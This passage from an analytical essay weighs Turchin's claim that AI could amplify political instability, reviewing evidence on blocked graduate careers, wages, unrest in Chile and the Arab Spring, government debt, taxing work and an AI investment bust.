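AI could supply the missing leaders by blocking the careers of people with advanced degrees, who tend to have the skills and connections to organize others. Some may become radicals, and they would find many discontented workers ready to follow. Turchin expects this destabilizing period to last about a decade. He thinks good policy could defuse the danger but has no confidence that American politics can produce such policy.

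In one version of the amplifier claim, angry workers and frustrated graduates might each do limited harm on their own, but they could bring down a government if the graduates led the workers.

The historical evidence for the argument is weaker than the essay suggests. Turchin calls the overproduction of young people with advanced degrees the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011, but he cites Goldstone's 1991 book, which was published 20 years before the Arab Spring. He also cites the Seshat database to support his claim that societies in this situation usually ended up in revolution or civil war, but Seshat's crisis data leave out most of the societies that stayed calm.

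### Why he singles out lawyers

Turchin considers recent law graduates the most dangerous group in the United States. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers, and a law degree is the surest route into American politics for anyone who isn't very rich. The country had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and four by 2010.

During the 1990s, the starting salaries of law graduates split into two groups. By 2020, about a quarter of reported salaries were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates in the lower group owed $160,000 or more. Turchin also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

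These figures are old. The United States had about 1.3 million lawyers in 2024, still just under four per 1,000 people, so the rapid growth ended around 2010. When a reader complained that the salary data were old, Turchin replied that the high earners were pulling further ahead but becoming fewer.

The threat from AI may also be smaller than the 44% figure implies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, include law among the office jobs with relatively low exposure to AI because it requires much human interaction. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* notes that regulation and legal risk make lawyers slower to use AI than, for example, software developers.

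Turchin's list of famous revolutionary lawyers is weak evidence that a surplus of lawyers causes revolutions, because lawyers are common among politicians of every kind. The list also includes Abraham Lincoln, who led a government against a rebellion. The number of American lawyers per person more than doubled between 1970 and 2010, and there was no revolution in that period.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

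The best-known evidence that AI is blocking careers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by three Stanford economists. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five equal groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

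Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by 10%. If the exposed occupations had grown like the rest, they would have had 110 young workers for every 89 they actually had, a shortfall of about 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

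The main problem for young people is getting hired. Firms hired fewer people in occupations exposed to AI, but employees already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

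Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn from years of practice. If so, firms still need senior accountants but can manage with fewer junior ones. This would block careers at the start, as Turchin fears, and eventually leave firms short of experienced people.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a broader estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organizations that study the labor market. They estimate that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued,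 and the organizations' researchers warn that AI may not explain all of the gap.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The main rival explanation is interest rates. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it harder to train beginners.

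Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similarly affected by each. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap at firms followed since 2018 (points) | Gap at firms followed since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
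| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Occupations most sensitive to high rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect of high rates on office work. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations made little difference to the gap.

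Allowing for education makes much more difference, cutting the gap by half or more. Of the four estimates in the last two rows, only the 9.1 is even marginally significant. If something other than AI, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, has reduced demand for graduates, the larger estimates include a decline that AI didn't cause. But if AI reduces demand for graduates because it can do what they learned in college, allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. Some evidence for this second explanation comes from jobs that few graduates do, where employment of young people still fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed.

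Part of the fall in exposed occupations also came before ChatGPT. These occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the others during the pandemic, up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which came before ChatGPT appeared, only returned them to their 2018 and 2019 level. AI is a plausible explanation for the remaining 17.

The gap may not be as large in the country as a whole. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average, and government survey data for 2022 to 2024 show a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 at ADP firms over the same period. The survey estimate is also consistent with no gap. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

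### Studies that find little effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had data on whether people and firms actually used AI, which the Stanford economists lacked. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared how users and non-users had fared since chatbots arrived.

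Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users' earnings and hours had changed, on average, by almost exactly as much as those of non-users, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found that, as in the United States, employment was declining among young people in occupations exposed to AI, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut junior jobs any more than other firms.

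This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, though it has two limitations. The data end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few firms had agents that could complete long tasks alone. Comparing firms can also miss harm that spreads across a market. If companies start writing their own advertisements with a chatbot, a copywriting agency may stop hiring juniors even though it has never used AI. The comparison would count the agency's lost jobs as evidence that AI was not responsible.

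Economists at the Budget Lab at Yale studied the whole American labor market for a Brookings article. They found that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An October 2026 update still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

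The Yale and Stanford results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall in that group amounts to about 1% of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national totals. The Yale economists say their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for harm to employment among new graduates, where any effect of AI should be easiest to see. It uses government survey data to measure their unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when most of them enter the job market. Unemployment was no higher than the usual summer peak, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true when the measure included people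 who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

### Graduates in jobs that don't need a degree

Unemployment figures can miss blocked careers, because most graduates who can't become analysts eventually take some other job. In *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) tracked graduates by the subject they studied, and measured how exposed to AI the occupations were that each subject used to lead to. Their data therefore include people who studied accounting but ended up working in a shop, whom a study of accountants would miss. The Census Bureau's version of the paper reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates of the most exposed subjects. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

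The best-known national figures point in the same direction but are less dramatic. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report on data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives an unemployment rate of 5.2% for recent graduates in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. But 42.5% of recent graduates worked in occupations that don't usually require a degree. Not all of them are failed elites, since some of these jobs are well paid or lead to better ones. The share has also been high for a long time. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, it was higher after the 2008 financial crisis, and even in 2017.

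New kinds of work could absorb some of the people who lose out. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users at firms that promoted AI had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings. But many moved into office and computer support jobs that don't require formal credentials, which helps people without degrees but means graduates face more competition.

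AI also makes it cheaper to start a business, and business applications are well above their pre-pandemic level. The ADP sample includes few firms with fewer than 10 employees, so if a graduate starts a company instead of joining a bank, the data would show one less bank job but probably not the new company. However, early research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that startups built around AI have smaller, more senior staffs, so they may not create many jobs for beginners.

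Students can also respond by studying something else. An economist at Goldman Sachs, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks this adjustment may be happening faster than in the past because AI gets so much attention. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, however, finds no sign that students are avoiding subjects exposed to AI. Even a quick response would not help people who have already graduated.

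AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to start professional careers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence shows more people starting in lower-level jobs, but it does not show mass unemployment among educated people.

### Wages and labor's share of income

In the ADP data, base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has followed much the same trend in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The 13% drop in graduates' earnings is compatible with this, because graduates can end up in lower-paid jobs even if the pay for each job stays the same.

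*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports the reverse of the Stanford result. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% loss in real wage growth where people used Claude the most. The loss was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. It is hard to see why AI would hurt service workers so much more than the office workers whose work most resembles what AI does, so something else may have affected their pay.

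If Edlich and Slok are right, the losses from AI have fallen mainly on poorer workers, so AI adds more to popular immiseration than to elite overproduction. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of 5.8 million workers, which would be serious for a low-paid family. But American GDP is about $30 trillion, so even if the whole amount went to the owners of firms, labor's share of income would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. That share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have isolated AI's effect on it.

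### Elites and hardship in Chile's protests

Turchin's argument also requires that blocked careers produce unrest. Unrest broke out suddenly in Chile in October 2019, after decades of growth. Incomes had doubled since the 1990s, and poverty had fallen from about 39% to 8%. Protests by high school students in Santiago spread across the country, and there were 3,300 protest actions in three months.

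*Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the three pressures of structural-demographic theory could explain Chilean unrest between 1938 and 2019. Its version of the Political Stress Index rose before the 1973 coup, the protests of the 1980s and the outbreak of 2019. The paper concluded that elite overproduction was one of the main causes.

Their statistics don't support this conclusion well. Instead of giving the pressures equal weight, they let the data determine how much each one mattered:

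PSI = (state pressure)^0.54 × (popular pressure)^0.36 × (elite pressure)^0.07

Under this formula, doubling state pressure raises the index by about 45%, doubling popular pressure by 28%, and doubling elite pressure by only 5%. The elite effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). Without elites, the index explained about 53% of the variation in unrest instead of 55%, but it did slightly better on a standard measure that penalizes unnecessary terms.

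They defend the claim that elites matter by pointing out that elite pressure rose before 1973 and 2019 but not before the protests of the 1980s, which failed to change the country's institutions. Perhaps hardship leads people to protest, and divisions among elites determine whether the protests change institutions. That would fit Turchin's argument well, but it rests on three episodes in one country.

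The study also doesn't measure blocked careers. It defines the elite by income, as about 1.5% of the population, so it leaves out people such as a young lawyer driving a taxi. Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues note that government-backed loans greatly increased the number of Chilean graduates after the mid-2000s, and that the economy couldn't absorb them all. This surplus of graduates may have contributed to the protests, but their index can't be used to test this.

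### Education and revolt in other countries

The Arab Spring is a better example of unrest involving frustrated graduates. *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (Campante and Chor, 2012) showed that schooling had expanded in Arab countries over the preceding decades while good jobs remained scarce. This mismatch was especially large in countries that had major uprisings. Campante and Chor later found, across many countries, that governments lost power more often when education levels rose and the economy was weak.

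After an uprising, it is easy to find causes that seem to fit, and the Arab countries also had autocratic rulers and rising food prices. Still, the research suggests that the gap between people's education and their opportunities matters, not education alone.

Education alone seems to make countries more peaceful. *ABC's, 123's, and the Golden Rule* (Thyne, 2006) found that countries with higher school enrollment and literacy were less likely to have civil wars between 1980 and 1999. *Breaking the Waves?* (Barakat and Urdal, 2009) found that a large population of young men was more likely to lead to armed conflict where few of them had a secondary education. These results are mainly about schools and armed conflict, while Turchin writes about universities and revolutions, so they limit his argument without refuting it. Well-educated people usually have decent jobs to lose by joining a rebellion,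 but AI could remove that restraint by taking those jobs away.

Peter Mott, a reader of Turchin's essay, raised two objections. The first is that the United States no longer has enough young people for a revolution. Turchin agreed that the most dangerous age group peaked in the late 2010s and is now shrinking, but replied that its size is not the most important cause of instability. An aging population may also make AI's effects easier to absorb, but only if firms hire people to replace retiring professionals.

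Mott's other objection was that American radicals have no shared story about a better future. He quoted Goldstone, who later wrote that he had understated the role of ideology in causing revolutions. Goldstone thinks people in distress will grumble or protest separately, and not unite, unless they have a story that makes the rulers look evil and change look possible. Turchin did not answer this point. The lack of a shared story may be temporary, since opposition to AI is becoming a political cause.

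Graduates' beliefs about AI's effect on jobs may matter more for political unrest than the effect economists can measure. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who sent about 450 applications and got 19 interviews but no offer. Many graduates in this position blame AI, while economists are unsure whether it is responsible. People can protest because of a false belief about why they can't find work, so AI could add to the anger even where interest rates are the real cause.

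### Graduates compared with other workers

So far AI seems to be hurting graduates more than most other workers. Many people without degrees do jobs that AI can't, and demand for these workers is holding up. The United States added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Clerks, bank tellers and receptionists are exceptions because their jobs are more exposed to AI. In the ADP data for occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, so experience may protect these workers less than it protects professionals.

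| | Graduates | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the weakness exist now? | Yes, mainly as jobs below their qualifications. Few are unemployed. | Yes, after decades of weak wage growth. Jobs are still increasing. |
| Did it raise the risk of crisis in the past? | Possibly, when education grew faster than opportunities. The Chilean data give little support. | Probably. Hardship helps to explain unrest in Chile and the Swing riots. |
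| Is AI making it worse? | Probably for new graduates, by an uncertain amount. | Little overall, but perhaps for clerical and low-paid service workers. |
| Are responses offsetting it? | Partly, through new tasks and new businesses. Evidence on changes of subject conflicts. | Partly, through growth in jobs that AI can't do. |

This division makes Turchin's alliance of angry workers and frustrated graduates less likely for now. A nurse or an electrician with a secure job has little reason to join an unemployed analyst in a revolution, and may not mind seeing the analyst's advantages shrink. The danger would be greater if AI and robots began to replace manual workers too, or if both groups lost their jobs at once in a recession.

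Governments can also affect whether the two groups lose out together. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to sending people money because a tight job market gives workers more bargaining power. His plan would give some graduates a position as well as an income, though few of those positions would be what aspiring senators and chief executives wanted.

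## Government debt, tax revenue and an AI investment bust

Sperling's plan to create public jobs would cost money, and many governments already borrow heavily. Rulers need money most in an emergency, when they have to pay soldiers and police, keep officials and powerful families on their side, and fund relief such as cheap food or fuel. A government that can't borrow more during a drought or a recession has to cut some of this spending just when people are most likely to resist, or raise money in ways that cause new trouble, as the Qing court did by selling degrees.

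*Fiscal Capacity and Revolutionary Destabilization* (Guseinov, Ustyuzhanin and Korotayev, 2026) describes how a debt crisis led to the fall of Sri Lanka's government in 2022. The government had borrowed for years in foreign currencies, and by 2021 it owed slightly more than the country's annual GDP. It had also cut taxes. To avoid cutting spending, it printed money, which pushed up prices and weakened the currency, so the foreign debts became impossible to repay. Protests began in March 2022, amid long power cuts and shortages of basic goods. On April 12 the government stopped paying its foreign creditors, the first default in the country's history. The prime minister resigned, the security forces did not stop crowds from storming the president's residence, and the president fled abroad.

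### Debt and revolution since 1950

Goldstone and others had long argued that states in financial trouble are vulnerable to revolution, but few researchers had tested the idea on modern countries. Guseinov, Ustyuzhanin and Korotayev combined two lists of revolutions with records of government debt from 1950 to 2024. Their data cover 6,911 country-years, in which 105 armed revolutions and 222 unarmed ones began. They estimated how a country's chance of revolution changed with its government debt in the previous year, and let this effect vary with GDP per person.

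In poor countries, more debt was associated with a higher risk of armed revolution, while in rich countries it was associated with a slightly lower one. For poor countries, the estimated chance of a revolution in a given year rises from 0.09% at the lowest level of debt to 6.8% at the highest. That range exaggerates the danger, because it compares a country that owes almost nothing with one of the most indebted in the data. For a country with a GDP per person of $1,500, the model's coefficients imply that doubling the debt raises the odds of an armed revolution by between 16% and 39%, depending on which other variables are included. The effect disappears at a GDP per person of roughly $4,500 to $7,100, far below the level of the United States or China.

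Guseinov and colleagues attribute the difference to how countries borrow. Rich countries mostly borrow in their own currency, for long periods, from lenders who trust them. Poor countries often owe foreign currency at high interest rates, so a fall in the exchange rate can quickly make their debts unaffordable. The government then struggles to pay its army, and elites who lose money may go over to the rebels.

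Debt had no clear effect on unarmed revolutions in either group. This is a problem for the theory, because unarmed revolutions are now the more common kind, and Sri Lanka's, which best illustrates the mechanism, was largely unarmed. One possible explanation is that a debt's currency and due date, which the study did not measure, matter more than its size.

The estimates may also be less precise than they look. The researchers calculated their margins of error by grouping countries into world regions, and there are too few regions for that method to be reliable. Countries sliding toward war may stop publishing debt figures, which would bias the sample. Unrest also adds to debt, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of debt on unrest. In its April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that a typical rise in unrest (one standard deviation) lowers growth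 by about half a percentage point and widens the deficit before interest payments by 0.2% of GDP. Using the previous year's debt reduces this problem, but unrest can build for longer than a year.

If the main result holds, it is a problem for the Political Stress Index. A 10% rise in debt raises the index by 10% in any country, but according to Guseinov and colleagues, the same rise would be a warning sign in Chad and almost meaningless in Japan.

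### A slow squeeze

Debt can harm a rich country without causing a revolution. In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zeng, Blank and Schroeder predict a spending squeeze where Turchin predicts a political crisis. Older people need pensions and health care, fewer workers pay taxes, and voters resist tax increases, so the state gradually becomes less able to provide what people expect. Politics may change direction, as it has with the rise of populism, but they don't expect the state to break down. They also doubt that frustrated elites are as dangerous as Turchin thinks, since people with high status and low incomes have long existed without causing instability.

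A comparison of four countries up to 2050 forecasts a fiscal crisis in China, a need for more tax revenue in India, and rough stability in Sweden and the United States. The forecasts are based on changes in the working-age share of the population. In China, that share falls by about 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak, compared with about two points in Sweden and India and at most about four in the United States.

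For the budget part of the model, Zeng and colleagues simply extended the trend in the ratio of revenue to spending from the last three years of their data. The projected ratio is almost flat for every country, including China. They based their forecast of a Chinese crisis on reasoning about the workforce instead. In December 2023, they also asked Anthropic's Claude for a forecast. It predicted that Chinese revenue would fall from 26% to 23% of GDP and spending from 35% to 31%, which would make the deficit slightly smaller.

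Their projections assume no pandemic, financial crisis or major war, so they can't show how a squeezed state would cope with such a shock. The two forecasts therefore conflict less than they seem to. A country could spend 20 years in the squeeze the Oxford researchers describe and then have the crisis Turchin expects.

### How much governments owe

The IMF's April 2026 figures show how widely debt varies.

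| Government debt (% of GDP) | 2019 | 2026 (projected) | 2031 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 206 | 204 | 193 |
| Italy | 134 | 138 | 136 |
| United States | 109 | 126 | 142 |
| France | 98 | 118 | 121 |
| China | 60 | 107 | 127 |
| United Kingdom | 85 | 104 | 103 |
| India | 77 | 83 | 78 |
| Germany | 59 | 65 | 74 |
| Low-income countries | 39 | 47 | 44 |
| World | 82 | 95 | 102 |

Debt relative to GDP is a poor guide to how much the debt strains a government's budget. Pereira reports in *Big economies, bigger bills* (2026) that interest takes close to 19% of the American federal government's revenue. In India, where debt is much lower relative to GDP, interest takes almost 40% of the central government's revenue. Low-income countries spend nearly 15% of their revenue on interest, a record, although their debt is less than half of their GDP.

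High debt also makes a government more sensitive to shocks. Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026) cites IMF research showing that a rise in interest rates does more damage to public finances when debt is already high. Part of this effect is arithmetic, and in that narrow sense the amplifier claim is true by definition. The added annual interest eventually equals the rate increase multiplied by the debt, so one extra percentage point costs 2% of GDP a year if a government owes 200% of GDP, but 0.6% if it owes 60%.

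Rodrigo Valdes, the head of the IMF's fiscal department, told the IMF (2026) media service that a proper reaction to government debt was "largely absent in many countries". The IMF expects American governments at all levels to borrow 8.5% of GDP in 2026 (Li Jia, 2026). Its staff urge tax rises or spending cuts equal to 4% of GDP, which would put American debt on a declining path (EconoTimes, 2026).

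Debt is falling on average in low-income countries, where Guseinov and colleagues argue it is most dangerous. But the weakest borrowers have not shared in this improvement. Among emerging-market governments with a B credit rating, which marks them as highly speculative, new bonds now last about eight years on average, down from 16 in 2017, so these governments will have to refinance sooner. Foreign aid to the developing countries that the IMF surveyed also fell from 1.8% to 1.5% of their GDP in one year.

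AI has caused very little of this government debt. The main causes were the pandemic, higher interest rates, aging populations, tax cuts and, more recently, military spending and high oil prices. If AI does amplify this weakness, most of the effect is still to come.

### Taxing work when AI does more of it

Most rich countries depend heavily on taxing work. Income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of all tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the US, individual income taxes supplied about 49% of federal revenue in fiscal 2024 and payroll taxes another 35%, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Part of the income tax falls on dividends, business profits and gains from selling shares, but most of the combined 84% still comes from work.

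If firms replace workers with AI, some income moves from wages to profits, which governments often tax more lightly. Suppose the average tax is 30% on wages and 15% on profits (invented figures). A shift of 5% of GDP from wages to profits would then reduce revenue by 0.75% of GDP. Edlich and Slok estimate that American workers have so far lost wages worth about 0.1% of GDP to AI, so any loss of revenue through this route is still tiny.

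The long-run danger is much larger. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing work, given that people work less as the tax increases:

maximum revenue as a share of GDP = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5 and labor receives 60% of income, taxes on work can raise at most 46% of GDP, at a tax rate of 77%. If labor's share falls to 20%, the maximum falls to 18% of GDP. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP from all taxes, and taxes on work alone could not raise that much if labor's share fell below about 29%. Labor's share today is roughly twice that, so this limit doesn't matter for the next few budgets, but it would in an economy that AI had transformed.

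The formula gives revenue relative to GDP, not in dollars. Korinek and Lockwood note that AI powerful enough to shrink labor's share would probably also raise output dramatically, so wages could still rise in absolute terms. That would help a government with old debts, because it owes a fixed number of dollars rather than a fixed share of GDP.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes, which owners of AI companies also pay when they spend their profits. Raising all current American tax revenue this way would require a tax of about 37.5% on purchases. They would also tax AI services that consumers buy, but not the robots and computers that firms use in production, because taxing those would discourage investment. They would tax AI systems' capital directly only in a more distant future economy where the systems consume much of what they produce.

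Governments have a workable alternative, but they may adopt it late. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments also introduced income taxes and value-added taxes in response to major changes in the economy, sometimes belatedly. The people who profit most from AI would also have the most to lose from new taxes and the most money to spend on fighting them, a pattern that structural-demographic theory associates with states in decline. A government that lost tax revenue worth 1% of GDP a year for a decade before reforming its taxes would add about 10% of GDP to its debt.

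### Growth, interest and the path of debt

AI can also reduce the burden of debt by making the economy grow faster. Each year, debt relative to GDP changes as follows:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + deficit before interest

Suppose a country owes 120% of GDP, pays 4% interest, has an economy that grows 4% a year including inflation, and balances its budget before interest. Its debt stays at 120% of GDP because the debt and the economy grow equally fast. If AI raises growth to 5%, debt falls to 118.9% of GDP after a year, an improvement of about 1.1% of GDP. A revenue loss of 1% of GDP would cancel nearly all of that improvement.

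| Growth | Interest rate | Yearly revenue | Debt after ten years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | Unchanged | 120 |
| 5% | 4% | Unchanged | 109 |
| 5% | 4% | Lower by 1% of GDP | 119 |
| 5% | 5% | Unchanged | 120 |
| 5% | 5% | Lower by 1% of GDP | 130 |

The same technology could therefore leave debt 11 points lower or 10 points higher after a decade, depending on interest rates and taxes. The table applies the new interest rate to the whole debt at once. In practice, the rate applies only as old bonds fall due, so a government with long-term bonds would benefit from faster growth for several years before it paid the higher rate.

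### How AI growth could ease debt

The IMF expects debt to improve if AI raises productivity sooner than forecast and real interest rates "do not react much". Its median projection puts global debt at about 99% of GDP in 2028, with a 5% chance of 85% or less. The lower figure could result from any favorable development, not just AI, but it shows that rising debt is not inevitable.

Japan shows how growth can help even the most indebted rich country. The IMF expects Japan's debt to fall by about 14 percentage points of GDP between 2025 and 2031, even though the government will keep running deficits, because the economy, measured in yen, is growing faster than the interest bill and the average government bond has more than nine years left to run. Most of this growth comes from inflation rather than productivity, and the benefit will fade as old bonds fall due. Still, growth produced by AI would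 reduce debt relative to GDP in the same way.

The table may understate the benefit, because it assumes that spending grows as fast as the economy. If a government spends 35% of GDP and keeps its spending on the old 4% path while the economy grows by 5%, spending falls to about 32% of GDP within ten years. The government would then be saving about 3% of GDP a year, which is more than the revenue losses considered above. Saving that much would be hard, since public employees would want their pay to keep up with everyone else's, but even half would make a big difference. Governments could also tax unusually high profits from AI heavily. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a tax on returns beyond what investors need doesn't discourage investment, although identifying those returns is difficult.

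Two things make this outcome less likely soon. First, interest rates may rise before productivity does, because companies building data centers compete with governments for the same savings. Li Jia lists AI's need for finance among the forces already raising borrowing costs, along with inflation and public debt itself. The yield on ten-year American government bonds reached 5.31% on October 5, 2026, the highest in over two decades. Second, with debt near its current level, the United States would need more than three extra percentage points of growth a year to match the 4% of GDP in budget changes that IMF staff recommend. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, though not obviously impossible if AI can do most kinds of work.

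In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI so far "debatable and not large". Past technologies often took years to raise productivity, so the lack of clear gains so far is only weak evidence against large gains later. Governments are already paying the higher interest rates but have not yet seen much of the growth.

### A fall in AI investment

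The boom could also end suddenly. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* attributed the November 5 fall partly to worries about how companies were financing AI and whether the spending would pay off.

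Furman estimates that building data centers has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imported equipment. Higher share prices, which make people feel richer and spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%. If that 0.6% disappeared and nothing else changed, the ratio of debt to GDP would rise by less than one percentage point. If tax revenue fell in proportion to GDP, it would fall by about 0.15% of GDP.

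Tax revenue might fall much further than that, because governments collect a lot from share sales and bonuses in good years. After the dot-com crash, US federal income tax receipts fell from about 10% of GDP in 2000 to 7% in 2003. Congress also cut taxes in those years, so the crash caused only part of the drop, but even a third of the drop is 1% of GDP.

The severity of a bust would depend on who has lent the money. The largest technology companies first paid for data centers mainly from profits but have since borrowed more. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that these companies could cover only about half of the $2.9 trillion the world would spend on data centers through 2028, and that private credit funds would supply around $800 billion of the rest. These funds lend investors' money outside the banking system. In one deal that year, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80%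 of a $27 billion data center project in Louisiana, which Meta leases. Euronews' *IMF signals austerity is back* (October 2026) described the whole boom as "credit-fuelled".

Shareholders who lose money in a crash usually don't have to repay anyone, but when borrowers default, their lenders may fail too and stop lending to healthy businesses. This is largely why the United States had a mild recession after the dot-com crash and a severe one after 2008. Private credit funds are somewhat safer than banks because they generally can't face a sudden run by depositors. But banks and insurers have money in these funds, and outsiders can't easily see how much they would lose in a bust.

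An AI bust could raise or lower governments' borrowing costs. In 2008, frightened investors bought American government bonds, which made federal borrowing cheaper. An AI bust could do the same, and it would also free savings that data centers now absorb. But the IMF finds that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of these bonds than they used to. Governments with poor credit would probably fare worse, since frightened investors tend to sell those governments' bonds first.

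### Politics after financial crises

If a bust became a financial crisis, history suggests that politics would change. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by 30% on average, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 13%. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments became more divided, and protests and riots became more frequent.

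Ordinary recessions and severe non-financial economic shocks did not have these effects. If an AI bust only lowered share prices and slowed growth, as the dot-com crash did, this research gives little reason to expect political upheaval. But if lenders failed and governments rescued them, voters might again conclude that ordinary people were paying for the mistakes of the rich. A rescue of AI investors might be even less popular than the bank rescues of 2008, since many voters already fear that AI will take their jobs.

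Public debt would then affect how severe the downturn was. In *Why Some Times Are Different* (2018), Christina and David Romer examined financial crises in 24 rich countries. Output fell by less than 1% where the government had low debt and the central bank still had room to cut interest rates, but by almost 10% where neither was true. This is some of the best evidence from modern economies for the amplifier claim, because similar shocks did far more damage to countries that were already weak. It also suggests that central banks could limit the harm from an AI bust today because interest rates are well above zero, unless high inflation kept them from cutting.

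Even then, a rich country would probably have a bad decade rather than collapse. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch found that most of the political effects had faded ten years after a crisis. Germany in the early 1930s was an exception, because voters who turned to the far right during the crisis helped bring to power a party that then abolished free elections.

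## War and rivalry between states

War can do the same damage as debt and hardship, only much faster. Governments borrow and print money to pay for it, food and fuel run short, and defeat discredits the people in charge. The German democracy that ended in 1933 had begun with a lost war. In the autumn of 1918, with the army in retreat, sailors mutinied, workers and soldiers joined them, and the emperor abdicated. Austria-Hungary broke up in the same weeks, and the Russian monarchy had fallen the year before.

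### How war breaks some states and strengthens others

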